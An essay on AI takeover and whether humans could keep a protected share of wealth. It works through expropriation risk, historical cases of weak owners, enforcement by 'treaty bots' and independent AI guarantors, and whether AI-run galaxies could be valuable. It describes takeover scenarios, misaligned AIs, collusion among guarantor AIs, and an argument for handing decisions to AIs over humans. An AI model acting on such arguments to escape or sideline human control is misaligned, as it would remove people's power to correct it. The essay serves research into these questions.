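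The part about expropriation assumes that AIs obey whoever holds office. If the AIs running courts, factories and armies refused illegal orders, a government would find it harder to take property. But a government at war would be tempted to make them obey, and its enemies might already have done the same with their own AIs.

The human share could also shrink without any theft. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that new industries would create most of the new wealth and that human investors would struggle to buy into all of them. The AIs would also know much more about the companies they ran than the shareholders would. If humans lost 1% of their share in each round of investment, they would have half of it left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners usually lose far more than 1%, and probably over half. If humans lost half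 each time, they would have less than a thousandth of their original share after ten rounds.

This matters less to the argument from abundance than it might seem, because owners can get richer while their share shrinks. If the economy doubled in each round, humans who lost half their share in that round would be as rich as before, and humans who lost 1% of it would be nearly twice as rich. Millidge himself thinks almost everyone might live in great abundance while the human share fell towards zero. But people would lose control, and without it they might be unable to stop a later change in the law that took the rest of their wealth.

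A commenter on the essay's LessWrong version, *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, replies that aligned AIs would remove the owners' disadvantage. If humans held most of the capital, most of the AI managers and workers would also be devoted to enriching them. That seems right, but humans with loyal AIs would have power of their own and wouldn't rely on the law alone.

### How low the yearly risk must be

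If humans have a constant chance *h* of losing their share each year, their chance of keeping it for *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. For a 90% chance of keeping it for 1,000 years, *h* must be about 0.0105%, or one in 9,500.

| Yearly risk of loss | Chance of keeping the share for 100 years | For 1,000 years | For 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
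| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone who expected to live for another thirty years might not worry about a 1% yearly risk of losing their share, but over a thousand years that risk would make the loss almost certain. To have a 90% chance of keeping the share for a million years, an owner would need a yearly risk of about one in 10 million.

Bostrom and Shulman add that a society of digital minds might go through its history much faster. If wars, revolutions and expropriations sped up in proportion, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. Suppose a society has one such upheaval every 200 years, and digital minds live through 1,000 years of history in each calendar year. A human who lived for 80 years would see 400 upheavals. Even if their property had a 99% chance of surviving each one, it would have only about a 2% chance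 of surviving them all.

Upheavals might not speed up this much, since armies and factories still take time to build. The yearly risk of humans losing their share could also fall. If it started at 1% and halved every ten years, they would have about an 86% chance of keeping their share forever. Bostrom and Shulman think AI might make such stability possible, because it could enforce laws and treaties far more reliably than human officials.

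### Weak owners in the past

In 1868 the United States signed a treaty at Fort Laramie that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. The Sioux had leverage at the time because they and their allies had made the army's forts along the Bozeman Trail too hard to hold. The treaty required three-quarters of adult Sioux men to sign any later sale of land. In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the hills, and miners rushed in. The government tried to buy the land, failed, went to war, and threatened to cut off the food rations many Sioux had come to depend on. Only about a tenth of the men signed the new agreement, but Congress took the hills in February 1877.

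The promise lasted less than nine years. The land had become more valuable, its owners had become weaker, and the promise's only guarantor was the government that wanted the land. The case also counts against Hanson's expectation that breaking contracts with one group would endanger all contracts. American settlers went on trusting their own deeds and courts, because the Sioux were plainly a separate group. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld compensation of $17.1 million plus a century of interest. The Sioux have refused the money, now worth over $1 billion, because they want the land back.

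Some small states have done much better. Liechtenstein disbanded its army in 1868, the year of the Fort Laramie treaty, and has kept its independence ever since. It is now one of the world's richest countries per person. It lies between Switzerland and Austria and has had little worth fighting over. Luxembourg was less lucky. The great powers guaranteed its neutrality in 1867, but Germany occupied it in both world wars because it lay on the way to France. It regained its independence each time only because other countries defeated Germany.

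Kuwait is rich but weak. Iraq invaded it in 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqis out the next year. The coalition was much stronger than Iraq, and its members wanted to discourage conquest and keep Iraq from controlling more of the world's oil. Kuwait also resembles the future that Hanson describes, since its citizens are a minority of its residents and foreigners do most of the work. But Kuwaitis control the police and can deport the workers, and humans living on the output of AIs might have no such power.

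Pensioners are Hanson's best example because they keep their incomes without force or work. But they have protections that humans among AIs would lack. They vote, and many have working children who care about them. Today's workers also expect to need pensions themselves, whereas no AI will grow old and become human. Even with these protections, pensioners can lose their savings to inflation without anyone breaking a contract, as happened in Russia in 1992, when prices rose about 26-fold.

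Japan's samurai lived on hereditary stipends that had once paid for military service. The government introduced conscription in 1873 and no longer needed them as soldiers. In 1876 it replaced the stipends with bonds that paid most of them much less, and the next year its conscripts defeated a samurai rebellion. This is close to what Kulveit and co-authors fear, though the samurai lost only part of their income and many found other work.

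Landed aristocracies are harder to judge. Millidge points out that they began the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. One LessWrong commenter objects that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others reply that this counts only the families that survived as nobles. Eighteenth-century Europe had three or four million nobles, and revolutions and land reforms dispossessed many of them.

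Landowners' fates depended largely on where they lived and what they owned. Russian landowners lost everything without compensation after the revolution of 1917. In Britain, cheap American grain reduced farm rents from the 1870s, and later governments taxed large inheritances heavily, but families that owned parts of central London remained very rich. Gradual change gave British landowners time to sell, invest in industry or marry into industrial families. Humans who owned something that AIs wanted and couldn't reproduce might do as well as the London families, if AIs still respected their ownership.

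*Against the permanent underclass* describes how Roman owners lost to their own guards. Senators reduced many free farmers to dependence but relied on outsiders to fight for them, and by the eighth century military elites had replaced the senators across the former western empire. The essay also cites the general Sulla, who seized power in 82 BC and had wealthy opponents killed and their property confiscated. Even a little independent power made these opponents a threat. A small human share might attract less attention than a senator's estate, unless AIs feared that humans could use it to build a rival.

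None of these cases shows a yearly risk as low as 0.01%. Two occupations of Luxembourg in about 160 years suggest a risk of over 1%. Liechtenstein's record is perfect, but a country with a 1% yearly risk would have about a one-in-five chance of lasting as long. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.01%, we would need about 30,000 years of combined experience without a loss, such as 150 years in each of 200 similar countries.

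### Safeguards for a small share

Humans would get the best terms by signing treaties early, while AIs still needed humans. The Sioux also negotiated the Fort Laramie treaty from strength, but they lost the land when their strength declined. Signing early is therefore not enough, and the treaty would also have to create a way to enforce it later.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AIs that enforce an agreement. Exact digital copies could stay committed to the same terms indefinitely, whereas human officials retire and their successors may want something else. Two sides that distrusted each other could build a treaty bot together, but this would fail if one side could hide a flaw that the other couldn't find. Alternatively, the less capable side could build it and the more capable side could inspect it, though the less capable side might not be able to build one that was good enough.

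Humans dealing with a superintelligence would probably face both problems, so they would need to build treaty bots while AIs were still close to human ability. The bots would then have to become stronger as other AIs did, while keeping their own goals unchanged. Treaty bots could also preserve bad terms, and Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could enforce tyranny for ever.

The treaty would also have to cover space. Bostrom and Shulman argue that existing property and territorial arrangements don't offer a stable framework, because nearly all future resources lie beyond Earth. A society that could use those resources might soon become much larger than one that couldn't, and could then easily coerce it.

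Having several guarantors could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose two independent AIs each have a 1% chance of failing in any year, either one can protect the human share alone, and the survivor always repairs or replaces the other before the next year. Humans then lose their share only if both AIs fail in the same year. The chance of that is 0.01% a year, just low enough to give humans a 90% chance of keeping their share for 1,000 years. Without repairs or replacements, both AIs would have failed after about 150 years on average.

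This calculation depends on the guarantors failing for different reasons. If a shared software flaw or a secret agreement had a 0.1% chance each year of removing all of them, the chance of keeping the share for 1,000 years would be about 33% with two guarantors and at most 37% with any number. Copies of one model would therefore offer much less protection than AIs with different designs, developers and interests. Bostrom and Shulman similarly recommend that several groups in society jointly supervise any AI army or police force, so that no one group could use it for a coup.

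Wider ownership might also help. If everyone owned capital, as Growiec and colleagues recommend, more people would have a reason to resist expropriation. If humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies, AIs could not attack those companies without harming themselves. But they could still cancel only the human shares, since a computer could instantly separate human owners from AI owners. Mixed ownership would protect humans only if other powerful AIs refused to recognize the cancellation.

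## What becomes of the rest

Suppose every safeguard worked, and humans kept a billionth of the reachable universe for as long as they wanted it. They would be rich and secure, but AIs would decide what to do with everything else. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the division was low-stakes, if one judged the whole future impartially and the other cared mainly about people alive now.

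### Why the human share nearly drops out

Let a future in which humans had everything be worth 1. Let *h* be the human share, and let *v* be the value that AIs produce from each unit of resources, as a multiple of what humans would produce from it. If value is proportional to resources, the future is worth

*h* + (1 − *h*)*v*.

When *h* is a billionth, this is almost exactly *v*. If AIs fill the galaxies with something worthless, *v* is 0 and nearly all the possible value is lost. If they do half as well as humans would, half of it is lost. If they do a thousand times better, leaving the galaxies to humans would have lost nearly all the value. If they create enough suffering, *v* is negative and an empty universe would have been better. Raising the human share from a billionth to a ten-thousandth would make humans 100,000 times richer, but if *v* is one half, it would make the future only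 0.01% better.

Forethought also considers impartial views on which the goodness of the future has a ceiling, so value isn't proportional to resources. A billionth of the reachable starlight is about as much as the Milky Way gives off. If one well-run galaxy came close to the ceiling, humans could make the future nearly as good as possible even if AIs wasted all the other galaxies. But if the badness of suffering had no such limit, enough suffering elsewhere could outweigh everything good in the Milky Way.

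### Minds that could do more with the same resources

Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons to think that *v* could be far above 1. Digital minds don't need food or houses. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life.

Digital minds might also have better lives than humans. A few moments in a fire can end a person's chances of having children, while no meal or sexual encounter adds nearly as much to reproductive success per second. Evolutionary pressure was therefore stronger for intense pain than for intense pleasure, and the designers of digital minds could correct this imbalance. Digital minds could also have deeper friendships and complete more ambitious projects, so their lives might be better even if pleasure isn't all that matters.

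In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being, the "utility monster", as an objection to utilitarianism. It gains so much from resources that the theory seems to require everyone else to sacrifice themselves to it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian view has this result. Once super-beneficiaries existed, the view would require humans to give up even their last billionth and die out, unless they were still useful.

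Many other moral views would forbid taking people's property for this purpose, or would allow communities to favour their own members. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have often used such favouritism to justify oppression. An AI that someone works with every day might also belong to their community more than a human stranger on another continent does. Shulman and Bostrom find a small protected share easier to defend as a compromise, and compare it to the expensive support that societies give to disabled people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

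Before super-beneficiaries exist, the question is whether to create them. On many views that value new happy lives, never creating them would be an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of most of the future's potential. On these views, humans could cause that catastrophe by keeping all the resources for themselves. The philosopher Nicholas Agar concludes nearly the opposite, that humans have a reason not to create beings whose claims would override human claims.

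### What a misaligned AI might do with the galaxies

A misaligned AI might never create any super-beneficiaries, but its projects could still have some value. An AI that made paperclips might enjoy making them, just as people enjoy collecting stamps. Consciousness may have evolved separately in octopuses and mammals, which suggests it isn't extremely rare among complex minds. An AI trained on human writing might also pick up human ideas about what is worth having. And if welfare consists in getting what one wants, the AI might not need to be conscious to benefit.

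These are good reasons not to assume that *v* is exactly zero, but they don't show that it is close to 1. Suppose an AI spent a thousandth of its resources on running happy workers and the rest on paperclips. Even if the workers turned resources into welfare as efficiently as any mind could, the AI would produce only a thousandth of the welfare it could have produced by aiming at it. If it used unconscious machines instead, the AI might be the only mind to enjoy billions of galaxies of paperclips. A theory of welfare based on wants doesn't clearly help, because one AI whose single wish came true might count for no more than one satisfied person.

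The workers might also suffer. In Redwood Research's notes, Greenblatt considers AIs whose goals are distorted versions of the ones their developers trained them on. He thinks they could make the universe somewhat worse than nothing, though probably much less bad than an AI that set out to create suffering would make it. In that case, human survival alone would not make the future good.

The loss from a takeover depends on what humans would have done instead. William MacAskill, a co-author of *Convergence and Compromise*, once thought that the expected value of the future, if civilization survived, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%. These figures are low partly because small moral disagreements could matter enormously. Two people who both wanted to create as much happiness as possible might disagree about which experiences were best, and each might think the other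 had wasted nearly everything.

If we expect little of humans, the impartial stakes are lower but still not small. If humans would achieve 5% of the best possible value and AIs only 1%, the difference of 4% is 40 million times as much as anyone could produce with a billionth of the resources.

"Human control" might also mean control by only a few people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that people in charge of an obedient AI could use it to seize power secretly or to manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders. A small group of rulers with bad values might use the galaxies no better than a misaligned AI would.

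The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, expects the right kind of AI to do much better than humans. The essay compares three futures. In the best, AIs discover the correct values, if there are any, and act on them. In the second, they follow a compromise between reasonable moral views. In the third, which Bentham's Bulldog expects if humans stay in charge, nobody directs the future according to any particular set of values. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the second and third futures each have less than a tenth of the value of the one before, so the third would have less than 1% of the value of the best.

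These guesses depend on AIs being much better than humans at moral philosophy, which nobody has shown. They also don't support leaving the galaxies to whichever AI ends up in control. Bentham's Bulldog thinks control by a misaligned AI would be extremely bad, and wants to hand decisions only to AIs that people have tested and have strong reasons to trust.

Some disagreement would remain even if everyone knew exactly what the AIs would do. A contributor to *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AIs might seem empty of what people value today, even if the AIs reflected carefully and did nothing cruel. The rival "worthy successor" view, which the contributor associates with Dan Faggella, is that a great future would have to be radically different from human life today. Someone who holds the first view could therefore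 see a galaxy of digital minds as nearly worthless, while someone who holds the second could see it as close to ideal.

### People who already exist

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". Views of this kind are called *person-affecting*. On a strict version, nobody has a reason to fill empty galaxies with happy minds, because leaving them empty harms no one. If people alive now are safe and have nearly everything they want from resources, they have lost almost nothing through the division.

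In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses a person-affecting approach to ask when to build superintelligence. He compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

Suppose, for example, that someone has 40 years left to live, but would live for 1,000 years if superintelligence went well and die at once if it went badly. If every year of life is worth the same, they should accept up to a 96% risk of death. If the value of their remaining life is proportional to the square root of its length, they should still accept up to 80%. These figures depend on survival and health, and would be the same whoever owned distant galaxies.

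Bostrom doesn't offer this as a complete moral view. In the comments on *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the LessWrong version of the paper, he says it might be one group in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories share the decision.

Strict person-affecting views have consequences that most people reject. Shulman and Bostrom point out that these views give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. A milder view would give existing people extra weight, but the reachable stars could perhaps sustain 10^48 digital minds for each person alive today. If so, the future minds would dominate any simple sum even if each present person counted a trillion times as much as a future one. A moral parliament avoids this by giving each theory a limited number of votes, regardless of how many lives are at stake under that theory.

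Some person-affecting views also include a strong duty to avoid creating miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones. On these views, a small human share is nearly enough if AIs leave the other galaxies empty, but not if they fill them with suffering.

The next table compares a future in which humans have 0.01% of the reachable universe's starlight with one in which they have all of it. In the middle column, the AIs create happy minds that produce 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of resources as humans would.

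| What matters | AIs create happy minds | AIs create only paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Present people's wants, if they level off early (1 − 1/*c*) | Loss of less than one part in 10^29 | Loss of less than one part in 10^29 |
| Present people's wants, if they are logarithmic | 12% loss | 12% loss |
| Total welfare | About 1,000 times better | 99.99% loss |
| Human control over how the galaxies are used | Almost all lost | Almost all lost |

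The first two rows assume that people care only about their own lives. Someone alive today who hopes the galaxies will be full of happy minds would care about the difference between the columns, even if they never left Earth.

### Losing the power to change course

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes three things people could lose. Under *domination*, AIs have illegitimate power over what people do. Under *incapacitation*, people can no longer build good lives for themselves. Under *disenfranchisement*, humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

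Rich and secure humans would escape incapacitation. They might still be dominated, because on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, people are dominated if someone could interfere with them at will, even if no one ever does. A treaty that AIs couldn't break might prevent this domination. But if the treaty covered only humans' billionth of the resources, humans would still be disenfranchised, with no say over the rest.

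Two futures could give everyone the same wealth but leave people with very different power over what happens elsewhere. If people learned that AIs were mistreating digital minds in another galaxy, they could stop it in one future and only complain in the other. According to *Misalignment or misuse?*, a takeover is especially likely to be a moral catastrophe if it disenfranchises all humans. Bales leaves open how bad each kind of disempowerment would be, and notes that a cruel dictator's loss of control is very different from the end of democracy.

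One reply is that most people decide very little today. Bentham's Bulldog points out that voters leave most decisions to representatives, that few people object to denying children the vote, and that nobody expects the public to choose which cancer treatments to develop. Keeping power with humans could also disenfranchise far more minds than it protected, because digital minds could vastly outnumber humans.

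The reply is less convincing about what humanity would lose as a whole. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and children grow up and get the vote. Even people without a vote have often forced changes. *Convergence and Compromise* credits much past progress against discrimination to oppressed groups that organized, protested and went on strike. But humans whose work nobody needed would gain nothing by striking.

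The ability to correct mistakes could be worth a lot even on an impartial view. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AIs will waste the galaxies, and that humans with enough power would notice and prevent this half the time. On average, their power would then save 0.5% of the value at stake, which is 5 million times as much as a billionth of it.

But humans could also use their power to block something good. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of wild animal suffering, which most people have never thought about, and expects that most would not care much even if a superintelligence told them it was important. If humans had a 1% chance of wrongly preventing the best use of the galaxies, they would do more harm than good in this example. So on an impartial view, human control is valuable only if people would do more good than harm with it. People who value self-government for its own sake would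 consider losing it bad either way.

Disempowerment is easier to defend when people choose it and can stop partway. Bentham's Bulldog recommends starting with lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and handing over most others only to AIs willing to revise their values. Humans left with a billionth of the resources after a takeover would have set no such conditions. If their descendants discovered a million years later that the AIs had made a terrible mistake, they could not make the AIs change course.
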